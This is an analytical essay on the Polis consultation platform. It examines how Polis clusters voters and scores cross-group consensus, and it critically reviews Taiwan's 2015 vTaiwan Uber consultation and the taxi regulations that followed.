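# Christopher Small and Polis in vTaiwan, Bowling Green and other public consultations

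## How Polis sorts participants and scores agreement

Polis is a website for consulting large numbers of people on a question. Participants write short statements of opinion and vote on one another's statements. The software groups participants by their votes, then identifies statements that have support in every group. Its makers began work on it in 2012. The Computational Democracy Project, a US non-profit, releases it as open-source software that anyone may run. Public bodies and civic groups in Taiwan, the United States, Austria, Finland and the Netherlands have held consultations on it.

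Christopher Small, a data scientist who co-founded Polis, is the lead author of two papers on it. He wrote *Polis* (2021), which describes the method, with Colin Megill, a technology designer and fellow co-founder, Michael Bjorkegren and Timo Erkkilä of the company Polis Technologies, and Lynette Shaw of the University of Michigan. The other paper, from 2023, is about using language models to help run such consultations. In the 2021 paper, Small and his colleagues credit the site with building shared understanding, discouraging trolling and directly affecting legislation, above all in Taiwan. With such claims, it is open to doubt whether the agreement is real and whether it changed any government's decision. Whether the agreement is real depends a good deal on how the software defines it.

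### From votes to opinion groups

Polis's makers call each consultation a conversation. The convener, the body that runs it, sets the question, invites people and usually writes some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. A participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement. Under strict moderation, a new statement stays hidden until the convener accepts it. Otherwise it appears at once, and the convener can remove it later.

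Polis does not let participants reply to statements. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, compares two different reasons Megill has given for this. In a 2016 blog post, Megill wrote that doing away with replies "gets you a matrix", a form of data that machines analyse well. In a 2022 public interview, the reason he gave was effort, because few people on social media ever write anything but nearly everyone will click.

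The matrix has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is recorded as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because few people vote on everything. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports that people submitted 197 statements in Taiwan's 2015 conversation about Uber, and that the average participant voted on 10.57 of them. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It also leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, because people with so little data would otherwise clump in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary".

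With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a 100-dimensional space, which can't be drawn. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which participants differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. Polis keeps only these two directions, which gives a flat map on which people who voted alike tend to lie close together.

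The filled-in votes distort this map. The analysis first subtracts each column's average, which turns every filled-in vote into zero and pulls the participant towards the centre. To compensate, the software multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that participant voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore moves to twice the original distance.

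K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. The method places K provisional centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until little changes. Polis runs this with K set to two, three, four and five, and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close participants are to their own group compared with the others. The display changes only after a new number of groups has scored best four times in a row. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find opinion groups and that K-means is an old method, very limited in the patterns it can detect. The project keeps K-means because its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

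### The consensus score

For every group g and statement c, the software next estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree:

P(g,c) = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

Both counts cover only the members of g. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they prevent two or three early votes from moving it to zero or one. A pass counts as a vote, so it raises the denominator and lowers the estimate.

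The group-informed consensus score of a statement (the 2021 paper has "group-aware") is the product of these estimates over all groups:

score(c) = P(g₁,c) × P(g₂,c) × … × P(gₖ,c)

Suppose that 100 people all vote on two statements, and that the software has sorted them into groups of 80 and 20.

| | Large group (80) | Small group (20) | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 agree, P = 77/82 ≈ 0.94 | 4 agree, P = 5/22 ≈ 0.23 | 80% | 0.21 |
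| Statement B | 56 agree, P = 57/82 ≈ 0.70 | 14 agree, P = 15/22 ≈ 0.68 | 70% | 0.47 |

Statement B ranks well above statement A, although ten fewer people support it. Each group counts equally, whatever its size, so the 16 people in the small group who do not support A are enough to give it a low score. This effect is intended, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. A single small group, if united in opposition, can keep a statement from scoring high even when everybody else supports it.

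Polis also picks out the statements that best represent each group. It divides the group's estimate for a statement by the estimate for everyone outside the group, and weights the ratio by a test of statistical significance. For the large group and statement A the ratio is about 4, so A would probably still appear in the results as a typical opinion of that group.

The ranking depends on how the software divides participants into groups. If the same 100 people, with the same votes, were split into two groups of 50, each with 40 agrees for A and 35 for B, A would now rank ahead of B, with a score of 0.62 to 0.48. The score also depends on the number of groups. Ignoring the small corrections, 75% support in every group gives a score of 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. The Computational Democracy Project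 acknowledges that the score "can vary significantly" with the choice of groups.

Connor objects that Polis's developers have turned consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern that a computer finds, and writes of "illusions of consensus". Connor relies mainly on Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The association gave up Polis after one trial because the statements that the software presented as consensus had no substantive connection with one another. Connor is right that Polis's consensus is a computed pattern. The software does not analyse the text of the statements (which is why it worked in Chinese without any adaptation), and a high score means that people in each group separately clicked "agree", without bargaining, conceding a point or accepting a package. But this does not make their shared support imaginary, and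 one association's experience is weak evidence about the tool in general. Connor found no other public criticism of the same kind.

A more testable suspicion is that statements win support across groups by being vague, but the evidence so far is against it. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected vaguer statements to attract broader support and found that they did not. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much raters disagreed about what it would permit or prohibit in concrete cases. They applied the measure to two large public discussions, one of them the Uber conversation, for which language models supplied 60 cases and played 30 raters. Vaguer statements seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The evidence is limited by its use of simulated raters, which Dong and colleagues had checked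 against human judgements in only one domain.

### Which statements people see

A participant who will vote on 30 statements out of 200 sees whichever 30 the software selects. Polis draws them at random, but with unequal chances. The 2021 paper gives each statement this weight:

priority(c) = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

The two P terms are the estimates from the previous section of the method, calculated over all participants at once. E is the statement's extremity, or distance from the centre of the map, which is large for statements that separate people. N is the number of votes so far. The last term starts at 9 for a new statement, falls to 3 after ten votes and approaches 1 as votes accumulate. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the software favours statements that help to place participants on the map, are likely to foster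 consensus, are new, or rarely receive a pass.

This formula includes a term for agreement but none for disagreement. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) uses the source code to calculate the effect. After ten votes, P(agree) is 11/12 for a statement with which everyone agreed and 1/12 for one with which everyone disagreed. The formula squares this ratio of 11, so, other things being equal, the software is 121 times as likely to show the first statement next. After thirty votes, it is 961 times as likely. These are the extreme cases. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement has an advantage of only about 3.4 to 1 over one that split its voters evenly, and a divisive statement's extremity will often offset some of that advantage.

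Routing affects which statements people vote on, though it doesn't alter their votes. People spend more of their time on statements that others already like, and if the first people to see an opinion are hostile to it or puzzled by it, it may hardly reach those who share it. When a convener reports that participants agreed with most of what they saw, that result is partly due to the routing formula.

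Polis has not always used the formula. According to Gelauff's reconstruction, every statement had an equal chance of being shown until January 2018 and again, because of a bug, from March 2025 to July 2026. Taiwan's Uber conversation, held before 2018, therefore ran without routing, as Small and colleagues also note.

When participants arrive also affects which statements they see, which Polis's makers listed among the method's limitations in 2021. Early participants miss statements submitted later unless they return, and early statements collect more votes. Few people seem to return. In the median conversation that Gelauff examined, 89.1% of participants voted in a single session, although the software recognises people only by a browser cookie and will count some returning visitors as new.

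### Agreement and groups in 119 conversations

Gelauff, a research affiliate of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, has done the broadest outside check of the method so far. No public index of Polis conversations exists, so Gelauff searched the web for them and recovered usable data from 271. The analysis covered the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear beginning and end. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, and ran for eleven days.

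The 119 conversations are not a random sample. One Slovak organisation ran 22 of them, and nearly a third of the votes came from a single conversation held by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018. The exported files record the votes but rarely show when a convener accepted a statement or what a participant saw, so Gelauff had to infer much of that. The study's design also cannot establish causes.

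Of the 21,432 statements on which at least ten people other than the author had voted, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. So agreement is the usual result on Polis, and the news that participants supported a particular statement is weak evidence of a breakthrough. To be informative, a consensus statement has to stand well above that baseline, and in groups that otherwise vote against each other. (Gelauff's test is a lenient one, met by any statement with more agrees than disagrees among all voters, and it leaves open how many statements reach, say, 70% in every group.)

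Routing does not seem to explain the share of statements that won majority agreement, because that share changes little with the number of votes. It is 80.2% among statements with at least one vote and 83.6% among those with at least fifty. Who wrote the statements may matter more. Among statements with at least seven votes, a majority agreed with 84.2% of those written by participants, but only 70.1% of the conveners' opening seeds. Participants may phrase statements so that others can accept them, but Gelauff could not tell whether this explains the difference. The months when the bug switched routing off would allow a proper comparison, but nobody has made one yet.

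The groups are less reliable than the votes. Because the software only tries values of K from two upwards, it always divides participants into at least two groups. It reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which the number was recorded. Some of those publics were surely divided in two. But if a conversation had no real division, the software would still split the participants, both halves would support much the same statements, and the score would come close to the square of overall support. The scores would then rank statements by popularity, while appearing to show agreement between two camps. A convener can guard against this by checking that the groups disagree sharply about something.

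Gelauff also recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, using the software's own range of two to five, and got the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. In 33 of the other 42, the recomputed number was higher. The numbers differ because Polis updates its map while votes come in, and each update starts from the previous one's axes and centres. Two conversations with identical final votes could therefore end with different groups if the votes arrived in a different order. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed groups are better. But since the score is a product over groups, adding a third group changes every statement's score and possibly the order of the statements. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting has closed, which seems a minimum requirement for publishing a claim of consensus.

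Missing votes add to the uncertainty. Small and colleagues called their treatment of them "somewhat ad hoc" and recognized that routing undermines it. The correction that pushes people outwards from the centre is based on the assumption that the statements someone has answered are a fair sample of all of them, but routing tends to show the more divisive ones first. This matters more when people answer fewer of the statements. Gelauff estimated that the median participant answered 93% of the available statements in 48 conversations with a short list, but only 15% in 64 open-ended ones. In open-ended conversations, a typical person's place on the map therefore depends on their votes on a small share of the statements. The estimates P(g,c) use only votes that people actually cast, but group membership comes from that map.

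Moderators can reject statements that participants submit, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators" who take care not to remove whole topics. According to Gelauff's tables, conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements across the conversations of both kinds, though the share was far lower in the typical conversation. Of the rejected statements, 1,212 had already received at least ten votes from other participants. These had drawn more passes than similar statements in the same conversations but not significantly more disagreement, as one would expect if conveners were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant text. The comparison cannot cover statements that strict moderators rejected before anyone saw them, and 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy had strict moderation.

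### Other summaries of the same votes

Polis's procedure is one of many possible, and until recently hardly anyone had compared it with the alternatives. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) notes that there is virtually no research on which algorithms such platforms should use.

Computer scientists have proposed two alternatives to Polis's method of choosing representative statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* treats the choice as the election of a committee, with each agree vote as an approval. A fair committee must contain something for every sufficiently large set of like-minded voters, whether or not a clustering method would have found them. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) object that the statements Polis selects to represent a group may contradict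 one another. Their method takes a list of which statements conflict and looks for consistent sets that represent as many voters as possible. Conflicts can be hard to judge, however. In their example, a Polis conversation on Canadian electoral reform, fourteen voters agreed both that the existing first-past-the-post system gives more stable government and that proportional representation would reduce wild swings in policy. Bernreiter and colleagues had marked the conflicts by hand, but a voter might well think both statements are true.

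In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) tested the three approaches in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns. The algorithm from the committee-election tradition consistently did better than Polis's own, although Venkat adds that it needs more theoretical work before practical use. The trial is more relevant to Polis's summaries than to its consensus score, because people may feel well represented by a list that gives every group its own statement, even if it contains nothing they all agree on.

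## The 2015 Uber consultation in Taiwan and what Polis's makers concluded

Polis owes most of its reputation to vTaiwan, a consultation process that grew out of Taiwan's Sunflower Movement. In that movement, students occupied the country's parliament for 22 days in 2014 to stop the government from forcing through a trade agreement with Beijing. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became digital minister, helped the protesters build their communications network, according to MIT Technology Review. Tang belonged to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists formed in 2012 out of frustration with government secrecy.

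That December, Jaclyn Tsai, the minister responsible for technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a website where the whole country could discuss policy. Barry (2016) reports in *vTaiwan* that Tsai offered in return to bind the government to the public will expressed there. Volunteers had the site running within weeks.

vTaiwan's first version used an ordinary online forum, which kept three volunteers busy full-time and drew an average of only tens of people per topic. It also needed everyone with a stake in a topic to turn up and agree to join a working group, which Tang says did not work for Uber. A co-founder of g0v had used Polis to settle a quarrel among conference organisers, and vTaiwan adopted it. Uber was vTaiwan's twelfth topic, by Barry's count, and it was the first large trial of Polis in national policymaking.

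Tang says the Uber process involved gathering facts from the people affected, using Polis to collect their feelings, interpreting the results at a broadcast meeting, and having cabinet members make a decision "informed by" the earlier steps. Barry describes a stricter last step, in which the government either writes the agreed points into its rules or explains, point by point, why it cannot yet do so.

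### The dispute and the conversation

Uber at first charged more than taxis, and the taxi trade tolerated it. UberX, its cheaper service, used private cars. According to Tang, UberX could undercut taxis because its drivers had no professional licence, its passengers had no insurance protection and it paid no tax. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded that the government declare UberX illegal. The ministry argued that Uber was running a transport business although it had registered for other activities, such as data processing. According to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), a court ruled for Uber in November 2015 and a higher court reversed the ruling three months later. The consultation took place in the summer of 2015, before either ruling.

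The convener asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. The instructions on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* (roughly, "UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), were to begin each statement with "I feel", keep to one feeling per statement and avoid questions.

Small and colleagues report that the facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups, and reached the general public through social media. They paid for Facebook advertisements to get a mix of men and women from different regions. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the software's seven-vote cutoff, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.

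Other accounts give different totals. *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng's day-by-day reanalysis of the conversation, counts 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants. The larger figure may include people who opened the page and voted little or not at all. Moats and Tseng's list of statements numbers people in the order they took part, and those numbers had passed 2,500 by 6 August. Moats and Tseng's totals average about 27 votes per person, more than twice the average in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, so the two works probably counted different sets of people.

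The software divided the participants into a group in favour of Uber and a group against it. The first axis of the map, which separated the two, accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The second accounted for 6.2% and seemed to follow attitudes to regulation in general. Small and colleagues attribute the steep drop to broad support for regulation, which left little disagreement for a second axis to capture. (The two axes together still leave out more than 70% of the variation.)

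One statement typical of the group against Uber called for shutting UberX down immediately, with no need for further opinions from the public. A typical statement from the other group was that its author preferred to call an Uber even when plenty of taxis were waiting in the street. Yet several subjects that divided the groups in one wording united them in another:

| Subject | Wording that divided people | Wording that most people accepted |
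|---|---|---|
| Taxis | Taxi drivers have bad manners | The government should respond to Uber by improving the supervision of taxis, so that they offer the same quality (95% of 233 voters) |
| Passenger protection | UberX's existing protection is already sufficient | UberX drivers should carry liability insurance for passengers (92% of 555 voters) |
| Safety | Uber drivers drive more safely than taxi drivers | Safety comes first, along with vetting, passengers' rights and drivers' benefits (94% of 471 voters) |

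The percentages come from Uber's August 2015 report on the votes, which appears on vTaiwan as *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告* ("Analysis of the opinions collected on uberX"). The best-known result concerns the statement about improving taxis. In *Crossing Divides*, a 2019 BBC article, Miller presents the statement as having 95% support across all groups, but only 233 people, about one participant in eight, had voted on it at the time of Uber's analysis.

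People were divided over judgements about one side, or about whether things are good enough as they are, while most accepted statements that set a standard for the future. These standards are more than platitudes, since some are specific and compulsory insurance would cost somebody money. But none of the three settles whether someone without a professional licence may drive paying passengers in a private car, the question the two sides were fighting about.

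### Who wrote the statements that people agreed on

From this conversation Small and colleagues conclude that consensus emerged from the participants themselves, and that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed much of it. They also conclude that deliberation can work far beyond the size of a meeting, and that such results have led to national legislation. (Taiwan's later rules for Uber are the test of the claim about legislation.)

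Their example of consensus that emerged is the demand for liability insurance. According to Moats and Tseng's list, however, the moderator's account posted that statement on 2 July, about two weeks before voting opened, and had posted a similar one about insurance for drivers two days earlier. The same account later posted the statement that the government should regulate all transport companies fairly and not protect vested interests, and 86% agreed with it.

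The list runs to 9 August and contains 145 statements, 65 of which moderators had removed. Of the remaining 80, 44 came from the moderator's account. That number exaggerates the moderator's influence, because many of the 44 are tidier versions of what participants had written. For instance, when one person submitted a long comparison of Uber's rating system with the lack of any sanction for rude taxi drivers, the moderator replaced it with a short statement that customers should be able to rate taxis. Such editing is reasonable, since nobody can give one vote to four opinions, but it lets the moderator decide which of the four to keep.

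To judge by the wording, participants wrote about ten of the fifteen statements that Small and colleagues list as the most widely agreed, including the one about improving taxis. They also called for insurance in their own words on the second day of voting, though by then they could have seen the moderator's version. The votes for insurance were the participants' own, but the convener had thought of the question first, and a pollster could have too. The taxi statement makes a better case against fixed polls. The official question was about Uber, and in late July a participant asked instead what taxis should learn from Uber. Nobody ran a conventional poll alongside the conversation, so how much one would have missed is a guess.

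### Found or produced

Tang has given two different explanations of the agreement. In one talk, Tang described people being persuaded. A statement to the effect that "we don't argue with criminals" began with 70% support and steadily lost it, until in the fourth week people settled on proposals the government could act on. On another occasion, Tang said that most people agree with most of their neighbours' points most of the time, and gave fair registration, insurance and taxation for UberX as examples. That would mean the conversation uncovered existing agreement.

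The evidence favours the second explanation. Support for a statement can fall without anyone changing their mind if later arrivals hold different views, and the make-up of this conversation did change. Moats and Tseng found that the group that wanted to regulate or suspend Uber was larger on the third day, but the pro-Uber group was larger by the end. They also describe a statement that citizens didn't need to give their opinions because the government should simply suspend Uber. Uber's critics liked it on the second day, but by the end it had more disagree votes than any other statement. An influx of Uber's supporters would be enough to explain that. Demonstrating persuasion would require showing that the same people later voted differently, which neither Tang nor Moats and Tseng do. Large-scale persuasion would also be surprising if, as in Gelauff's typical conversation, few participants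 came back after their first session.

The collection of statements did develop. Although Polis has no reply button, Moats and Tseng noticed that statements came in waves and seemed to answer one another. Praise for Uber's low prices, for example, drew a complaint that its pricing made no sense. Some people evidently read what others had written and looked for a better way to put their own point, which is a limited form of dialogue.

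The change in the number of groups is weaker evidence of people coming together. In Miller's account, taxi drivers, Uber drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers began in four corners of the map, and the four groups became two as people wrote more nuanced statements. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* excerpts a 2016 post in which Tang also describes four groups quickly merging into two, with the critics of Uber at 45%. Moats and Tseng found four groups on the first day, but could not tell what distinguished them. There were three groups on the second day and two on the third, when there were only 40 statements. The statement about improving taxis came more than a week later. Such an early fall from four groups to two probably reflects the software's groupings stabilizing as votes came in. Two opposing groups are also not obviously closer to consensus than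 four small ones.

Moats and Tseng suspect that the software may even have sharpened the division. Participants split into two groups, which they could see on the screen, slightly before they turned from how to regulate Uber to whether Uber was any good. Moats and Tseng add that the convener's yes-or-no question may have encouraged two camps from the start. Small and colleagues themselves warn against narrow yes-or-no questions. But Moats and Tseng acknowledge that they cannot infer what caused what from a gap of a few days in one conversation.

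Their other objection is that the two groups were never really separate. Their maps link people to the statements they agreed with, and many links cross from one group to the other. Members of the anti-Uber group often liked its low prices and flexible work, and many in the pro-Uber group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. The maps leave out disagree votes, though, so they make the two sides look closer than they were. Small and colleagues' own plot is better evidence for the objection, because it shows one broad spread of people, with a pole at each end, that the software has cut in two. The disagreement about Uber was real and was the largest in the data, but for people near the middle, it meant little which group they were in.

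### Whom the participants spoke for

The facilitators stopped recruiting once they thought they had enough people to gauge public sentiment, and Small and colleagues compare the turnout favourably with that of opinion polls. The comparison is misleading, because a poll of a thousand people can represent a country only when the pollster selects them at random or corrects for how they differ from the population. People joined the Uber consultation because they had received an invitation, seen an advertisement or cared about Uber. According to the consultation page, the system was meant to reveal the different groups and what they had in common, not to count heads.

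Uber's analysis shows how much the mix of participants could affect the results. One seed statement was "I have used the Uber app", so Uber could compare people who agreed with it to the rest. Among users, 83% said they felt safe in an UberX car, even though it had no special markings and the driver might have no professional licence, because the app recorded every trip. Among non-users, 45% said so. UberX's existing protection for passengers was sufficient according to 81% of users and 34% of non-users. Uber concluded that experience of the service creates trust, but it is at least as likely that people who already trusted Uber were the ones who used it. Either way, recruiting more Uber passengers would have raised overall support for such statements.

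The Taipei Times (2016) cites an ordinary poll which found that 76.4% of residents in Taiwan's six largest municipalities wanted Uber to stay so that the public had more choice. The poll took place sixteen months after the consultation and used a different question, but its result doesn't suggest that the consultation had attracted an unusually pro-Uber crowd.

Group-informed consensus offers some protection against a lopsided turnout, but only if the smaller group includes the people whose agreement matters. Small and colleagues write that nearly everyone, "even the taxi drivers", saw Uber's arrival as an opportunity to improve transport, but they do not say how many taxi drivers voted. The moderator posted "I am a taxi driver" as a seed statement, which would have allowed a count of the drivers, but later removed it. The group against Uber included people who enjoyed using the service,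 so its votes cannot be treated as those of the taxi trade.

### The meeting of 27 August 2015

People from the taxi trade spoke at the stakeholder meeting. According to the transcript on archive.tw, about thirty people introduced themselves, including officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries, transport scholars, three Uber representatives, managers of the Taiwan Taxi company and the chairman of the Taipei Taxi Commercial Association. Nobody introduced themselves as an Uber driver. Nearly 200 people were watching online by the end. Shareable gives an attendance of 1,875, which may count everyone who opened the broadcast.

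Tang opened with six recommendations from the Polis conversation and said that some contradicted one another. The transport ministry and Uber then had fifteen minutes each to respond. Both could endorse "fair regulation", but each took the agreed statements as support for its own position. Uber told the meeting that 80 to 90% of participants wanted new regulation, and that the existing rules did not suit people who shared their own cars in their spare time. Its written analysis had left out another widely agreed statement, that Uber should come up with a convincing answer to its tax problem. The ministry's official replied that Taiwan's taxi licensing already provided the rules people were asking for. Uber set the fares, assigned the drivers and handled the payments, so in the ministry's view it was running a taxi business and should be licensed as one.

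The discussion of insurance was similar. Uber said it provided an extra NT$20 million of protection. One attendee asked which company had issued the policy, and whether a passenger hurt in Taiwan would have to claim in the United States or the Netherlands. Uber's representatives said they would help with claims, that there had been none so far, and that they did not have the policy with them. Uber's lawyer later promised to send it to Tsai's office. Participants on Polis had agreed overwhelmingly that there should be insurance, but it took a few minutes of questioning in person to reveal how little anyone knew about Uber's policy.

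Both sides made some concessions at the meeting. Uber's lawyer indicated that getting drivers to obtain professional licences was not a great problem, and that the real obstacle was the requirement to buy new vehicles. Taiwan Taxi's managers said they could match Uber's service if the government let them vary their fares. The association's chairman admitted that taxis needed to improve and said he wanted to cooperate with Uber, within the taxi licensing system. This is better evidence than the votes that part of the taxi trade accepted the need for change. The transcript contains no promise by Uber to encourage its drivers to register as taxi operators, although Shareable reports that Uber agreed to do so. Uber's lawyer in fact asked whether Taiwan needed another taxi company.

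The claim that Polis can scale up deliberation is therefore only partly right. It let well over a thousand people help set the agenda, compared with the tens who had used the forum, and it gave officials and companies a list of public views that they had to respond to. But the process still needed moderators, although Barry says otherwise, and people still asked for reasons and got answers in a room of about thirty people. The facilitator described the exercise so far as "stage zero", the collection of opinions. Tsai closed the meeting without announcing a decision. She asked Uber to disclose its income in Taiwan and to say whether its Taiwanese company would take responsibility in disputes between passengers and drivers.

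## What Taiwan's government did with vTaiwan's results, 2016 to 2026

On the consultation page, vTaiwan's organisers had promised only to ask the transport ministry for a response and then decide whether to open another stage of discussion. The ministry issued its first new rules fourteen months after the stakeholder meeting, by which time Taiwan had a new president, Tsai Ing-wen. Uber joined the taxi system three years after that.

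### How Uber came to work with taxis

The government had settled much of its position before anyone voted on Polis. According to *調查報告* ("Investigation report"), issued in July 2018 by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, the ministry met Uber on 14 January 2015 and repeated three "red lines" that the vice-premier had drawn. The government treated private and commercial vehicles separately and would make no exception for Uber, Uber answered to the transport ministry as a transport business, and it had to pay tax on its Taiwanese income. The ministry's research institute also had a taxi project under way that covered Uber, according to a scholar working on it who spoke at the August 2015 meeting (transcript on archive.tw, 2015).

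On 24 November 2015, Uber's Asia-Pacific head promised the cabinet that the company would talk to Taiwanese insurers about covering passengers, pay tax, and either apply to run a taxi dispatch service or work with licensed transport companies. The consultation may have contributed to these promises, although the highway authority had also been fining Uber since September 2014. The Control Yuan found that no concrete steps followed. In July 2016, drivers took 2,000 taxis to parliament and the presidential office to demand a crackdown on Uber.

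On 25 October 2016 the ministry completed its rules for "multi-purpose taxis", which Tang calls e-taxis. Taipei City Government's *汽車運輸業管理規則部分條文修正條文對照表*, a clause-by-clause comparison of the old and new transport regulations, shows that passengers book these taxis online. The cars may be any colour except taxi yellow and may not pick people up in the street. Before the trip, the passenger sees the car's plate number, the driver's registration and ratings, and an estimated fare. The Taipei Times reported that the fare could not be lower than an ordinary taxi's, and the ministry said it would keep pursuing Uber's unlicensed cars and increase the fines.

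Parliament then raised the maximum fine for unlicensed taxi services to NT$25 million, effective 6 January 2017. Over the next five weeks the highway authority fined Uber 43 times, a total of NT$1.031 billion (about US$33 million), and Uber paid none of it. The Control Yuan considered such repeated heavy fines unreasonable.

Uber suspended its service on 10 February. An official quoted in Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017) denied that the ministry wanted to drive the company out and suggested that it work with taxi firms. In a blog post a week before the suspension, Uber (2017) called the demand that it register as a taxi company absurd and said that its Taiwanese insurance partner had drawn up a policy but had doubts about putting it into effect. Almost eighteen months earlier, Uber's representatives had come to the stakeholder meeting without their insurance policy.

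Uber returned to Taipei on 13 April, this time with licensed rental-car companies, as Toh reported in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension* (2017). The highway authority (交通部公路總局) welcomed the arrangement in *樂見 Uber依法與在地租賃車業者合作* (2017) ("Glad to see Uber working lawfully with local rental companies"), but repeated that Uber must accept regulation, pay tax and carry insurance. Taxi drivers complained that many Uber drivers were tied to a rental company in name only and were in practice running taxis.

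In February 2019 the ministry proposed Article 103-1, which would require rental companies to charge by the hour or the day. Uber's Amit Jain told Tang that 95% of the rental drivers' trips lasted less than an hour, according to SayIt's *2019-04-10 Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019). The proposal received more than 7,000 comments on Join, the government's own participation website. When the comment period ended, the ministry announced that its "direction remains unchanged", as Lee reported in *No compromise reached in 'Uber Clause' consultations* (2019).

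Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had excluded it, along with drivers, rental firms and consumers, from the consultation. That is an exaggeration, because its executives had met Tang, then a minister, while the comment period was open. They raised, among other things, the need for a physical meter in every multi-purpose taxi, and Tang replied that an app could replace the meter. The ministry later allowed these taxis to tell passengers the fare in advance through an app, according to the Taipei Times. But neither the meeting nor the 7,000 comments changed the outcome on the main question.

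Article 103-1 took effect in June 2019, and the ministry began enforcing it on 1 December, with fines of up to NT$90,000. A drivers' alliance estimated that Taiwan had about 12,000 Uber drivers, of whom 7,000 to 8,000 had a taxi driver's certificate but only 2,000 to 3,000 had taxi plates. In April Uber had said it had "no plans to become a taxi operator". Uber's *A Path Forward* (2019), published on 1 October, announced that the company would move to the multi-purpose taxi scheme and serve taxi fleets as a technology platform. Tang later described Uber as a fully registered taxi fleet.

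### The agreed statements and the rules

Participants in 2015 had agreed on insurance, tax and better taxis. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), they also agreed that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms.

| Agreed in 2015 | What the government did | What came before |
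|---|---|---|
| Insurance for passengers | Multi-purpose taxi operators must insure passengers | The minimum cover is the one for taxi dispatch companies |
| Registration | Drivers need a professional licence and taxi registration; private cars remain barred | The ministry had ruled out an exception for private cars in January 2015 |
| Tax | The tax authority pursued Uber for unpaid sales tax | The ministry had told Uber to pay tax in January 2015 |
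| Drivers free to join several fleets | An operator may not list a vehicle that another operator has listed | |
| Taxis as good as Uber | Multi-purpose taxis offer ratings, fare estimates, recorded routes and electronic payment | These were new rules in October 2016 |

The ministry had made its demands on tax and registration before the consultation started. The government pursued the tax through a general overhaul of its rules for foreign online services, which Fortune (2016) reported that August. Public support may have strengthened the ministry's position, but it wasn't the source of the policy. The rules went against the consultation's results on drivers' freedom. The clause ties each car to one operator, although a driver may still be able to take bookings from several apps because it applies to vehicles.

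The improvement of taxis is the best case for vTaiwan's influence. Tang told Jain in 2019 that the government had created the e-taxi as part of the result of the 2015 consultation. Tang was well placed to know, but not neutral. The official reasons for the rules are to help taxis find new customers and to serve elderly and disabled people, tourists and rural areas. The Control Yuan describes the scheme as a response to Uber, modelled on Uber's own service. Neither mentions vTaiwan. vTaiwan probably contributed to the rules, but how much is unknown, because a ministry facing angry taxi drivers and a popular app might have written similar ones without any consultation. Few taxis took part at first, with 1,112 multi-purpose taxis by April 2018, or 1.3% of all taxis.

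The government sided with the taxi trade on the question that had divided participants, which was whether drivers without a professional licence could carry paying passengers in their own cars. It had said in January 2015 that it would. Uber had read the votes as a call for new rules. The rules it got created a new kind of taxi with a minimum fare, although people in both opinion groups had liked the company's low prices. Small and colleagues' claim that such results led to national legislation is imprecise here, because the rules for multi-purpose taxis and Article 103-1 were ministry regulations. The act of parliament in this history raised the fines, and legislators proposed it after the taxi protests.

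Tang gives a more favourable account of the outcome, saying that Uber became a taxi company "not because we forced them to" but because social norms called for it. That is hard to believe after NT$1 billion in fines and a rule that outlawed most of Uber's rental trips. Tang's claim of wider benefits is more convincing. Taxis no longer have to be yellow and may raise their fares when demand is high, provided they don't charge less than the metered fare. Carers in rural areas can form co-operatives under the same law and take elderly people to hospital for a fee, which Tang says was illegal before.

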